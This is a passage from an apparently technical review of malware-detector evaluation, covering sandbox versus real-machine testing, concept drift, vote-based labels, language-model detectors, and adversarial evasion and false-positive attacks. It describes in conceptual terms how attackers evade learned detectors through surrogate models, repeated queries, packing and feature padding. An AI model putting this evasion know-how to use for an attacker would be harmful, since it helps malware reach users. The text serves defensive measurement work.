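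Filtering also leaves behind clean files that are hard to classify. The real-machine test used files that earlier layers had been unable to clear, yet Microsoft was the most common publisher of the clean programs. Nearly all of its programs were updates to its antivirus product, and these make sensitive changes to a computer, much as malware does. When these updates were the only clean files, the AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%. The sandbox test set contained only two such updates.

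Filtering doesn't explain why the rate was 49% rather than 63% on real machines, or why it fell to 17% after training in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues attribute much of this to behaviour that depends on the environment. A program may wait for a user's click, look for particular software, or find that a server it needs is offline. They measured the distance between traces of the ransomware WannaCry, from 0 for identical traces to about 1 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.16 between two traces from the same sandbox, 0.44 between two real machines, and 0.67 between that sandbox and a real machine.

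A model trained in a sandbox learns patterns specific to the sandbox. In one sandbox dataset, a file name connected with Spotify appeared in 3% of the training programs, all of them malicious, while on real machines it appeared in 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Malware that detects a sandbox also tends to stop early, so the model learned to treat very short traces as suspicious, although on real machines they are no more likely than other traces to come from malware. Training on real machines avoids these mistakes, but the same malicious program can still score differently on two computers, so a detector may catch it on one and miss it on the other.

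The remedies helped only a little. Resampling the sandbox malware to match the families on real machines raised the detection rate from 16.7% to 20.0%. Then adding a training penalty for representing two traces of the same program differently, which encourages the model to ignore the environment the program ran in, raised the rate to about 22%. The detector trained on real machines improved from 49% to 52% with the same penalty and a softer way of labelling uncertain files. The test had only about 400 malicious programs, so that gain amounts to around ten of them.

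All the malware in the real-machine set had already got past the vendor's defences and infected someone's computer. The 49% detection rate applies to this leftover malware, so it is a poor estimate of the share of all malware that a product stops. Kaya and colleagues give the example of static layers that catch 95% of malware and a behavioural layer that catches 80% of the remainder, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural layer caught 49% of the remainder, the total would be about 97.5%, and if it caught 17%, about 96%.

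The researchers had too little malware for separate validation data, so they selected their best models on the test sets, which makes the results look better than they should. But they had only about 500 malicious programs from real machines to train on, and a vendor has far more. Detection rates were 35%, 41% and 46% when they used a quarter, half and all of their training data, so a vendor would probably do better than 49%. The researchers doubt that more data would bring the detection rate near 95%. The study is also limited because its traces come from a single company's customers and date from 2018.

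### Files newer than the training data

A detector in use mostly classifies files that are newer than the ones it was trained on. Malware and clean software both change over time, which researchers call concept drift, and a detector becomes less accurate unless it is retrained.

Many tests split files at random, which hides drift. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide a collection into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested. The training files then include close relatives of most test files, and some files that appeared years after the ones being tested. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) called this temporal bias and argued that it had inflated published results on Android malware.

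In *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of that work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues tested two detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malware. The detectors were Drebin (the weighted-sum detector) and a neural network that uses the same features. Their main measure was F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Cross-validation gave 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for the network. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the scores were 0.47 and 0.36.

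Four years without retraining is a severe test, and few vendors would wait that long. F1 also doesn't show how much of its fall comes from missed malware and how much from false alarms, and it varies with the base rate because precision does. One version of Drebin had an F1 of 0.39 when malware made up 10% of the test apps and 0.80 when it made up 90%, although recall hardly changed.

Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

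- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malicious and clean files in each test period must come from that same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in use. For Android they found estimates between 6% and 16% and chose 10%.

The second rule, that malware and clean apps should come from the same period, prevents a detector from learning to separate them by age. If the malware in a collection is older than the clean apps, a system function introduced in between looks like a sign of a clean app. Breaking this rule doesn't always raise a detector's score. Drebin scored 0.30 in a test that broke it, compared with 0.47 in the realistic test.

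Drift can be slight over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained their *EMBER2024* detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12, and the area under its precision-recall curve was still 0.997. The detector evidently still handled new versions of known families well. When they limited the test malware to 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, the area fell to 0.899. Part of that fall reflects the changed proportion of malware, because clean files now outnumbered it by more than 100 to 1.

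Malware can also be hard to detect without being new. Joyce and colleagues reported an area of 0.572 for malware that antivirus products recognized only on a later scan. These 6,315 files come from all 64 weeks of the collection, so many are no newer than the training data. The area is far lower than for the new families, even though malware was more common in this test (2% of the files against 0.9%), so the files themselves must be harder to detect.

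### Labels taken from votes

Even this set leaves out malware that no product ever detects. Like *EMBER2024*, most large collections take their labels from antivirus verdicts on VirusTotal, but the number of detections needed to label a file as malware varies. Kan and colleagues require at least four, and Kaya and colleagues require more than five. A malicious file that every product misses is labeled clean, so a detector that correctly flags it is counted as making a false positive.

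Small numbers of such files matter when the false-positive rate is low. If a share *e* of the supposedly clean files is really malware, and the detector flags a share *q* of it, then

measured FPR = (1 − *e*) × true FPR + *e* × *q*.

Suppose one in 1,000 files labeled clean in a test is actually malware, and the detector flags half of these. An actual false positive rate of 0.1% would then be measured as 0.15%, and a rate of 0.01% would be measured as 0.06%, six times too high.

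The opposite mistake also occurs. Programs from Roblox, a popular game platform, sometimes set off antivirus products. In the real-machine data, Kaya and colleagues found that six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training set had enough detections to count as malware, while none of the 29 in the test set did. The trained model gave Roblox programs an average score of 40%, around three times the average for clean programs. When such a score crosses the threshold, the model raises a false alarm because of earlier false alarms in its training labels.

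Voting works best when the voters judge independently. Antivirus products often don't, because some license another company's detection engine, so Joyce and colleagues count only products without known ties. Copying is harder to correct for. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), an appendix to a regular AV-Comparatives test of commercial products, reports that some vendors, when disputing its findings, assume that a clean file must be malware because other vendors detect it on a multi-scanning service. AV-Comparatives says it increasingly observes this "copycat behaviour".

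The appendix lists what each product flagged, and the lists overlap heavily. Of the 20 products, 15 raised an alarm on the same clean software package. Several of them have identical lists of false alarms, which suggests a shared engine, but counting each set of matching lists once still leaves ten. *EMBER2024* requires only five detections for a malware label, so the overlap shows that a vote of five can be wrong. It doesn't prove that products copied each other, since the package may simply look suspicious, and different products may have flagged different files within it.

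Researchers often discard files on which products disagree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the hardest cases, which a detector in use must still classify. In the real-machine test, 27.7% of programs had between 1 and 19 detections. When Kaya and colleagues left these out, the detection rate rose from 49.5% to 66.9% with no change to the detector. *EMBER2024* leaves out a narrower range of detection counts, so its figures probably improve less.

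The softer labels mentioned above are an attempt to keep these files. A training program with *d* detections gets the label (*d*/20)^0.75, capped at 1, so five detections give 0.35. These labels raised the detection rate of the best design by only about one percentage point, but raised that of a more complex network from 43.5% to 49.2%. Kaya and colleagues nevertheless judged that label noise had little effect on their measurements, because 97% of the labels in the real-machine training set agreed with more recent ones. But only about 3% of that set was malware, so there could be as many changed labels as malware programs.

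### Clean files that a test leaves out

False-positive rates likewise depend on the choice of clean files. A test can easily include too few clean packed programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which restores itself in memory when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide code from static analysis, and legitimate developers use them to save space or discourage copying. A detector that has learned to associate packing with malware will also flag some of the legitimate programs.

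Suppose 2% of the clean files on a network are packed, and a detector flags 5% of those but only 0.05% of other clean files. Its false-positive rate on the network would be about 0.15%. A test without packed clean files would measure a rate of 0.05%, even if it used millions of files.

Measured figures for packed clean software are harder to find. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) includes packed legitimate programs and installers among its 297 clean Windows files but gives no separate rate for them. Joyce and colleagues record the packer used for many of their malicious files, but they derive this from antivirus detections, which their clean files by definition lack.

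A collection can also make detection too easy if its clean and malicious files differ in ways unrelated to harm. Among Choi's Windows files, 88% of the 32-bit programs were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit programs. A simple model that used only the processor type caught 85% of the malware at an FPR of 11%. Adding four more facts, such as the file's size and whether it had a digital signature, raised the detection rate to 94% and lowered the FPR to 6%. On a network with many old 32-bit business programs, such a model would raise far more false alarms.

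AV-Comparatives tests commercial products separately for false alarms. It collects clean files independently of the vendors and counts how many applications each product wrongly flags. In March 2026 the counts ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's score if it has more than 10 false alarms, as nine of the 20 products did. The test covers whole products, not just their learned models, but detection names such as "Generic ML" suggest that learned models raised some of the alarms.

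These counts can't be converted to false-positive rates because the appendix does not give the size of the clean set. Ten false alarms would be 0.1% of 10,000 files but 0.001% of a million. Several alarms on one application also count as one. The counts are still useful for comparing products, which is how AV-Comparatives presents them, but a difference of one or two may be due to chance.

AV-Comparatives expects most false alarms to fall on files with at most several hundred users, since vendors soon notice and fix an alarm on a popular program. A typical user would therefore see false alarms less often than the number of wrongly flagged files suggests. AV-Comparatives doesn't accept a file's rarity as an excuse, because the faulty rule that flagged it could later flag a common file.

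### Detectors built on language models

Some recent systems use a large language model to decide whether a file is malicious. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype in which a language model runs reverse-engineering tools on a file and gathers evidence until it can classify the file. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, gave models program code that a decompiler had turned back into readable form. Choi gave six models the same static features of each file. In *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), eight models examined a limited part of each program and could flag it, clear it or escalate it for further analysis.

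| Work | Test files | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Public Windows drivers | 83% | 2% |
| Microsoft | Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 26% | 4% |
| Chawla and Prasad, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Windows programs from 2017 | 74% | 14% |
| Chawla and Prasad, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Windows programs from 2025 | 59% | 14% |
| Choi, six models | Windows programs | 77–99% | 0.3–18.5% |
| Choi, six models | Linux programs | 59–95% | 0–3.3% |
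| *TRIAGE-CPG*, escalations counted as alarms | Windows programs | 77% | 6% |

Most of these false-positive rates are well above the 0.1% that products usually need. Systems with such rates are better suited to the end of a detection chain, where few files arrive and an expert would otherwise have to examine them.

Microsoft tested Project Ire on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. All of the files were newer than the language models' training data. Compared with the driver test, the detection rate fell by more than two thirds and the false-positive rate doubled. Moving a threshold can't make both errors worse, so the files must have been harder for the system to tell apart. They differed from the drivers in difficulty, age and type, and the two tests don't show how much each difference contributed.

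Precision fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.89. The published rates imply that roughly half the files in each test were malware, which kept precision high. An alarm multiplied the odds of malware by about 40 for the drivers but only by about 6.5 for the hard files. If one hard file in 100 had been malicious, precision would have been about 6%. A base rate near one half may well be realistic for files that have reached expert review. In that setting, Project Ire found about 570 malicious files, missed about 1,600, and raised about 70 false alarms.

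In Chawla and Prasad's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose from 83.5% on the older files to 94.7% on the newer ones, even though its recall fell from 74% to 59% and its false-positive rate stayed at 14%. Precision rose because malware made up 81% of the newer set and only about half of the older one. The newer set also had just 28 clean files, mostly drivers and low-level tools chosen because they resemble malware. The model flagged four of them, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 4% to 33%.

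Further training on 200 of the older files raised recall on the newer ones to 84%, and the model flagged six of the 28 clean files. The paper concludes that this version beat XGBoost, a decision-tree method, whose accuracy it reports as 74%. But the paper's own counts give XGBoost an accuracy of 88% and the language model 83%, so the comparison is unreliable.

A language model that returns a verdict instead of a score has no threshold to adjust, so the choice of model largely fixes the operating point. On Choi's Windows files, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 99.3% of the malware and flagged 18.5% of the clean programs, while Gemma4-31B caught 76.7% and flagged 1.7%. The operating point also depends on the files. GPT-OSS-20B caught 95% and flagged 10% on Windows, but caught 59% and flagged 0.3% on Linux. Qwen3.5-397B had the best Windows result, catching 96.7% with one false alarm, though 297 clean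 files are too few to rule out a true false positive rate above 1%.

The rates also depend on how a test treats files that the system can't process. Chawla and Prasad left out programs whose decompiled code was too long for the models. Choi kept 11 malicious files that every model failed on, mainly because the extracted data were too large, and counted them as misses. Choi's choice is closer to what happens in use, where a detector still encounters malware that it can't read.

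Tests also define "hard" files differently. Choi chose the quarter of files on which a model using only simple facts, such as processor type and file size, was least certain. That model's accuracy was 71% on these files and 91% overall. Language models asked for a direct verdict lost between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on these files, so files that were hard for the simple model were often not hard for them. Project Ire's selection was much stricter, because its hard files were ones that no other automated tool at Microsoft had been able to classify.

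## Evasion attacks and the false-negative rate

He and colleagues found that attacks on every stage of a learned detector's life, from its training data to its use, frequently have the same aim, which is to escape detection. An evasion attack pursues that aim by altering the malware itself. Let *x* be a malicious file that the detector flags and *x*′ an altered version of it. The attack succeeds if

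*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, *s*(*x*′) < *t*, and *x*′ still does the harm that *x* was written to do.

The last condition is often the hardest to meet. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still recognizable, but arbitrary changes to a program can stop it from working. A detector may well give a broken program a low score, but letting it through does no harm. A test that doesn't check whether the altered malware still works can overstate how well an attack succeeds.

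### Why a learned detector can be evaded

A learned detector judges a program by features that were more common in either malware or clean software among its training files, not by working out what the program will do. Many features of clean software have nothing to do with being harmless, and a malicious program can have them too.

Drebin, the Android detector that adds up weighted features, shows the problem most simply. Its score is

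*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*₁ is 1 if the app has feature 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*₁ is the weight that training gave to that feature. Features typical of clean apps tend to get negative weights. If a malicious app scores 0.8 above the threshold, added features whose weights sum to −1 will bring it below, even though every incriminating feature is still there. More complex models don't simply add up weights, but they too can let signs of clean software outweigh signs of malware. A monotone detector, whose score can never fall when features are added, closes this route.

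Removing incriminating features is harder, because the malware may need them to function. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related obstacle, the inverse mapping problem. An attacker may be able to calculate feature values that the detector would pass, but a working program with those values may not exist. This is one reason results for altered feature values don't carry over directly to altered files.

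An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model and calculate which changes would lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's output. If the output includes a score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the detector still flags the file. A verdict alone provides much less information. Attackers can also train their own detector, called a surrogate, and hope that files that evade it will also evade the target. He et al. judge that many published attacks assume too much knowledge to be practical.

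### From attack success to missed malware

Suppose attackers alter a share *q* of all malware, chosen without regard to whether the detector would have caught it. Let *a* be the attack success rate, the share of altered files that now get through among those the detector would have flagged. The detector then loses *q* × *a* of its former detections:

TPR after the attack = TPR × (1 − *q* × *a*)

FNR after the attack = FNR + TPR × *q* × *a*.

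The invented detector has a TPR of 82% at its middle threshold. If attackers alter half of all malware and succeed with 80% of it, the TPR falls to 49% and the FNR rises from 18% to 51%. The false-positive rate stays at 0.1% if the threshold doesn't change, because the clean files are the same. In the example with 1,000,000 files a day, precision falls from 7.6% to 4.7% because there are fewer true alarms and the same number of false ones.

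The attack success rate covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so it doesn't show how much the attack raises the false-negative rate. If a detector already misses 90% of malware, evasion can raise its false-negative rate by at most 10 percentage points. If every attack succeeded, the attack success rate would be 100%, the same as for a detector that caught nearly all malware before the attack and none after it.

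### Moving the malware curve

The formula takes the success rate *a* as given, but *a* depends on the threshold. Suppose attackers lower the score of every malicious file by one point. In the invented example, the mean malware score then falls from 4 to 3, while the mean for clean files stays at 0.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR before | TPR after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 75% | 21% |
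| 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 46% | 43% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 61% | 24% | 61% |

The same alteration succeeds about three times as often at the strictest threshold as at the loosest. At a threshold of 3.72, most of the malware that the detector catches scores less than one point above the threshold, so a small drop in score is enough to evade detection. At 2.33, most of it scores more than one point above. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding false-positive rate. This pattern depends on the alteration lowering every file's score by the same amount. An attacker who keeps altering a file until it passes could reach a high success rate at any of these thresholds, but would need larger changes at the lower ones.

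Evasion can also raise the false-positive rate, even if the attacker changes no clean files, because an operator who notices the extra misses may lower the threshold. Restoring the TPR to 82% requires a threshold of 2.09, which raises the FPR to 1.8%. In the daily example, false alarms rise from 1,000 to about 18,300. If attackers had shifted only half the malware, restoring the TPR would still raise the FPR to about 0.7%, or about 6,700 false alarms a day.

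Restoring the old rate may be a poor choice. It catches about 35 more malicious files a day but adds 17,300 false alarms, or nearly 490 for each extra file caught. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, leaving the threshold alone is better than restoring the old rate. With that weighting, the ideal threshold moves only from 3.15 to about 3.04. The detector still misses about half of the malware there, because moving the threshold can't remove the overlap that the attack has created between the two curves.

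### One attack, several headline figures

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered two large collections of real Windows malware, one sorted by family and the other by type (trojan, spyware and so on). They measured the results with EMBER, a 2018 decision-tree detector and forerunner of the *EMBER2024* detector.

| | Sorted by family | Sorted by type |
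|---|---|---|
| Original malware missed | 57.9% | 26.2% |
| Detected files that evaded after alteration | 98.4% (18,441 of 18,750) | 92.2% (23,239 of 25,204) |
| Altered malware missed | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Rise in the miss rate | 34.6 points | 67.3 points |

The attack had a higher success rate on the family collection, but it raised the miss rate nearly twice as much on the type collection, because EMBER had caught a far larger share of that malware before the attack.

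The family collection also violates the formula's assumption that a file the detector missed will still get past it after alteration. With *q* = 1 and *a* = 98.4%, the TPR should have fallen from about 42% to 0.7%. It fell only to 7.5%, because EMBER flagged 3,001 altered files that it had passed in their original form. An attacker who could check both versions against EMBER would keep the original in such cases. That would give a fourth figure for the same experiment, a miss rate of about 99.3%.

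All these numbers come from a test that gave the attacker an advantage. Košťál and Jureček ran up to six attack set-ups on each file and chose the best result using EMBER's scores and, to some extent, file size. They didn't check whether the altered programs still worked. Their threshold of 0.871 had kept the FPR below 0.1% for an earlier version of the model, but they didn't measure the FPR for the version they used.

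The choice of target detector mattered even more. The newer *EMBER2024* detector flagged 97.6% of the original files in the family collection, compared with about 42% for EMBER, and attacks against it succeeded relatively rarely. Košťál and Jureček report that none of the attacks they tried seemed able to evade advanced detectors within reasonable limits of time and file size. The 98.4% figure is therefore mainly evidence about EMBER, an old detector that many researchers still use as a benchmark.

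### Android detectors that reveal only a verdict

*REPLICANT* gives the attacker much less information. McFadden and colleagues trained seven kinds of learned detector, each on three feature sets, with Android apps from a collection of 224,965. About 10% of the apps were malware. The attacker is a program that learns by trial and error on a surrogate detector, earning a reward whenever it gets a malicious app past the surrogate. It can then submit up to 20 versions of each malicious app to the target, which returns only "malicious" or "clean". On average, 78.8% of these apps evaded detection.

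That average covers 1,764 surrogate-target pairs, some closely related and others different in almost every respect. The table compares the full attack with a simpler one that alters an app until the surrogate labels it benign, then tries the altered app on the target.

| How the surrogate differs from the target | Attack with up to 20 tries | Altered file made on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Different training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
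| Different type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Different model, features and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Feedback from the target matters more here than a close match between the two detectors. The attack with repeated tries did better even in the hardest pairings than the simpler attack did in the easiest ones. The results also varied by target. In the hardest pairings, one detector let through 41.1% of the apps under the attack with repeated tries and 4.2% under the simpler one.

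The 78.8% covers only malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack. This makes the comparison between detectors fair but leaves out most of the malware. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022. If attackers had altered all the 2022 malware and got 78.8% of what the detectors would otherwise have caught past them, the miss rate would have been about 92%. Roughly 64 points of that would come from ordinary misses, many of them due to concept drift, and 28 from the attack. This estimate is rough because malware that every detector recognizes may be harder to disguise than the rest.

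Drift also made evasion easier. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the same year as the target's training data, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. This is probably because, as malware changes, the files that a detector still catches score closer to its threshold.

The labeling threshold also affected the results. The main experiments counted an app as malware if at least two products on VirusTotal flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues raised the threshold to four, which made the labels cleaner, the miss rate before the attack fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, while the attack success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to better surrogates and to a larger pool of malware that all the detectors caught.

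All these figures have two limitations. The tests calculated how each change would affect an app's features, using changes designed to leave its behaviour intact, rather than rebuilding and running every altered app. The paper also reports the detectors' normal performance as F1, without a fixed false-positive rate, so we can't tell how well the attack would work against a detector held to a 0.1% false-positive rate. This matters because a stricter false-positive limit made evasion easier in the bell-curve example.

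McFadden and colleagues then retrained the detectors on altered malware with the correct label, a defense called adversarial training. After 15 rounds, two white-box attacks succeeded only 9.9% and 16.3% of the time. The average F1 in the first month of use fell from 80.4% to 74.8%, which could reflect more misses, more false alarms or both. The protection was also narrow. When the defender had trained against only half of the available alterations, the stronger attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when all the alterations were allowed.

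### Evading one detector but not another

Two years earlier, Salman and colleagues had tested whether malware altered to evade one detector would also evade others that work differently. They used MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees based on hand-designed features. Their third detector, which is not learned, computes a similarity hash, a short code that changes little when a file changes little, and compares it with the hashes of known files.

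The attack on MalConv was white-box, and the attacks on the other two detectors were black-box. MalConv's TPR on 2,765 malicious files fell from 80.1% to 38.2%, so it lost about half of its detections. The researchers also altered the clean files to make them look malicious, so the rise in FPR from 8.2% to 81.8% is not an effect of evasion. Only 606 malicious files went through all three attacks successfully, and the detectors' TPRs can be compared directly on those files.

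| Malware | MalConv | Random forest | Similarity hash | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7% | 72.8% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Altered to evade MalConv | 39.8% | 61.9% | 97.2% | 76.4% |
| Altered to evade the random forest | 89.3% | 61.1% | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Altered to evade the hash | 76.2% | 66.3% | 10.4% | 54.3% |

Each attack weakened the detector it targeted more than the others. The changes made to evade the random forest even made MalConv better at recognizing the malware. Salman and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among different detectors can substantially reduce the effect of an attack on one of them.

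The vote's 94% detection rate on the original malware overstates how well it would detect new malware. The hash detector scored 100% because its database already contained the original test files. It would have no match for new malware, so the vote would succeed only when both learned detectors raised an alarm. Both did so on 54.1% of the original malware, which is almost exactly the vote's detection rate when attackers evaded the hash. The vote would therefore detect about 54% of new malware even before an attack.

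The result also covers only the files that the attack program could process, which were 82% of the malware when it targeted MalConv but only 34% when it targeted the random forest. With that program, an attacker could not raise *q* above about 0.34 against the random forest, even if the attack succeeded on every file it could process.

The weak transfer in this study is compatible with the strong results of *REPLICANT*. A file made to evade one detector gives the attacker only one try at another, and that try is less likely to succeed if the two examine different things. *REPLICANT*'s attacker can keep trying. Its simpler attack, which got only one try, succeeded 43.3% of the time on average, and overlap between the three Android feature sets may have raised that rate. A mix of detectors therefore protects best against an attacker who can't test files on the whole mix.

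### Commercial products and malware in circulation

Attacks developed on research models usually do worse against commercial products. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* cites an attack that evaded a decision-tree detector 74.4% of the time and MalConv 97.7% of the time, but commercial antivirus products only 48.3% of the time. Košťál and Jureček review one whose success rate fell from 53.8% against EMBER to an average of 2.3% against commercial products. They also cite an attack whose developers claim success rates of 92.6% and 98.5% against two commercial products, so some of these products may still be easy to evade.

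In their own tests on VirusTotal, most of ten leading products resisted the altered files, but some other engines were highly vulnerable. Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they submitted their files to VirusTotal. Fewer engines flagged each malicious file after it was altered, but very few files evaded more than half of the engines. Customers may see different results from those in both tests, because vendors can configure their engines differently on VirusTotal and may leave out cloud-based analysis of behaviour.

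*Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports evasion rates from 20.0% to 87.8% across seven named commercial products, each tested with 90 runs. When the researchers repeated the test a month later, the rates ranged from 18.9% to 83.3%. These are shares of attempts in an experiment, so they aren't the products' false-negative rates for malware in general.

Evidence from malware in circulation is less direct. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files because antivirus products recognized them only on a later scan. These files are examples of real misses, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the main collection took a fixed number of files each week and so doesn't show how much malware there was in total.

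The set also does not show why the products missed these files. Some malware writers may have tested their files against antivirus products before releasing them, and other files may have been new. PDF documents make up about 13% of the set but only 2% of the malware in the main collection. Differences in how well products cover each file format may therefore explain some of the misses, although the weekly quotas make the comparison rough.

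### Whether ordinary disguise matters more

Malware authors hid their programs from antivirus products long before those products used machine learning. They still use packers and other obfuscation, which make code hard to read without changing what it does. A sceptic could argue that these methods account for most evasion in practice, and that attacks designed against a particular model matter mainly in research.

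The experiments partly support this view. In *REPLICANT*, a program that chose its changes at random, with the same 20 tries, succeeded 59.4% of the time. The best earlier attack designed for Android reached 65.2%, the best one adapted from work on Windows malware 73.2%, and the trained attacker 78.8%. Random changes therefore achieved about three quarters of the trained attacker's success rate. Against commercial products, random changes sometimes did better than learned ones. They succeeded 11.7% of the time against the products where the learned attack fell to 2.3%. In another early experiment that Košťál and Jureček describe, a median of 54 out of 65 engines flagged the original malware, 26 flagged it after learned changes, and 16 flagged it after random ones. Packing was the most consistently effective change across that experiment's data sets.

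Packing is also common in real malware. Joyce and colleagues could name the packer for 99,235 of their malicious files, about 6%. The true share of packed files is probably higher, because antivirus detections don't always include the packer's name.

But ordinary disguise can itself look suspicious. Salman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that using a popular packer makes a file more likely to be flagged. They also trained a model to tell altered programs from originals. For the changes aimed at MalConv and the random forest, it recognized over 99% of the altered programs and misclassified about 2% or fewer of the originals as altered. For the changes aimed at the hash, it recognized only 71% of the altered programs and misclassified 30% of the originals. A vendor that has seen enough examples of a disguise may therefore be able to treat it as evidence of malware, but an attacker who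 chooses changes based on the detector's response can adapt.

A malicious file may score low because its author calculated the changes or because a standard packer hid the code. Both move the malware curve towards the clean one and affect the error rates in the same way. The sceptic's argument is about *q*, the share of malware that authors alter with a learned detector in mind, which none of these studies measured. With an attack success rate of 79%, the invented detector's TPR at the middle threshold would fall from 82% to 79% if *q* were 5%, and to 50% if *q* were 50%.

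Measuring *q* would be difficult even with good data. McFadden and colleagues note that malware authors continually adapt their programs to avoid detection, so concept drift partly results from evasion. Some of the 63.8% of malware that their detectors missed before the experiment began may already have been altered to avoid detection.

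## Attacks that make clean files look malicious

The simplest false-positive attack is evasion in reverse. An attacker takes a clean file *x* and makes an altered version *x*′ for which

*s*(*x*) < *t*, *s*(*x*′) ≥ *t*, and *x*′ is still harmless.

The last condition excludes files with working malware added to them, because a detector is right to flag those. If the added material never runs, the file is still clean and the alarm is false, even when the material comes from a real virus. An attacker can also leave the clean file unchanged and mislead the people or systems that decide what counts as malware.

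An attack that makes a clean file look malicious differs from an accidental false alarm only in intent. Both count as false positives in a test, and an analyst may not be able to tell from the flagged file which one occurred.

Flooding analysts with real but trivial alerts is a different tactic. Suppose someone sends 1,000 old, well-known malicious files a day to the network in the running example, where the invented detector raises about 82 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. If the detector catches all the old files, the analysts have nearly twice as many alarms to deal with, but the extra alarms are all correct, so the false-positive rate stays at 0.1% and precision rises from 7.6% to 52%.

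### Where a single targeted false alarm fits

The standard way of classifying attacks on learned systems comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*. It sorts them by three properties:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the data on which a system trains, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished system.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack denies people the use of something, usually through false positives.
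- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

In this scheme, getting a detector to flag one company's program is a targeted availability attack. Barreno and colleagues give a similar example, in which a merchant wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper with the same title as the NIST terminology, defines an availability attack in two ways that conflict for targeted attacks. It first defines one as an attack that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable, and shortly afterwards as one that blocks harmless inputs through false positives. An attack that makes a detector wrongly flag one accounting program, and changes nothing else, fits only the second definition,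 because it stops people using the program but leaves the detector usable.

Later work on malware either adopted the broader definition or left this case out. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček define availability attacks as those that raise both error rates. They call their own false-positive experiment "targeted" and "exploratory" but don't say whether it violates integrity or availability. In an earlier paper, they and a colleague had called such an attack an integrity attack with the classes swapped.

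*SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on learned malware detectors, lists three aims an attacker may have: to cause as many false negatives as possible, to cause particular false negatives, or to "frustrate" the defender by making the detector unusable, for example through a very high false-positive rate. The list does not include causing one particular false positive. The survey also found that researchers had studied the first aim far more than the other two.

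The 2010 definition handles the targeted case best because it covers attacks that interfere with people's normal work even if the detector has not failed altogether. The categories can still overlap in practice. Huang and colleagues point out that someone whose spam filter blocks many legitimate messages is likely to turn it off, which lets the spam through. A spammer could therefore cause false positives to get false negatives.

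### Altered clean files in the laboratory

Kozák and Jureček compared the two directions of attack on the same detectors, EMBER's decision-tree detector and MalConv. They took seven programs that researchers had built to disguise malware and changed them so that each altered a clean file until the detector flagged it. One program attacked both detectors, so there were eight pairs of program and detector. The letters in the table stand for the seven programs.

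| Program | Target | Altered clean files flagged | Altered malware passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MalConv | 97.6% | 56.0% |
| B | MalConv | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| C | Decision trees | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| D | MalConv | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| C | MalConv | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| E | MalConv | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| F | Decision trees | 30.3% | 36.1% |
| G | MalConv | 16.3% | 36.3% |

Neither direction was consistently easier. Attacks succeeded more often on clean files in three pairs and on malware in five. The average success rate was 62% for clean files and 59% for malware when each of the eight pairs counts equally, but 54% and 57% when each file does. Program C did better with clean files against the decision trees and better with malware against MalConv.

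These success rates cover only the files that an attack program changed. Kozák and Jureček discarded the rest, which left between 1,321 and 3,158 clean files for each pair. The detector had already misclassified most of the discarded files, so leaving them out fits the usual definition of attack success. But they would also have discarded any file that a program failed to alter for another reason, instead of counting it as a failure.

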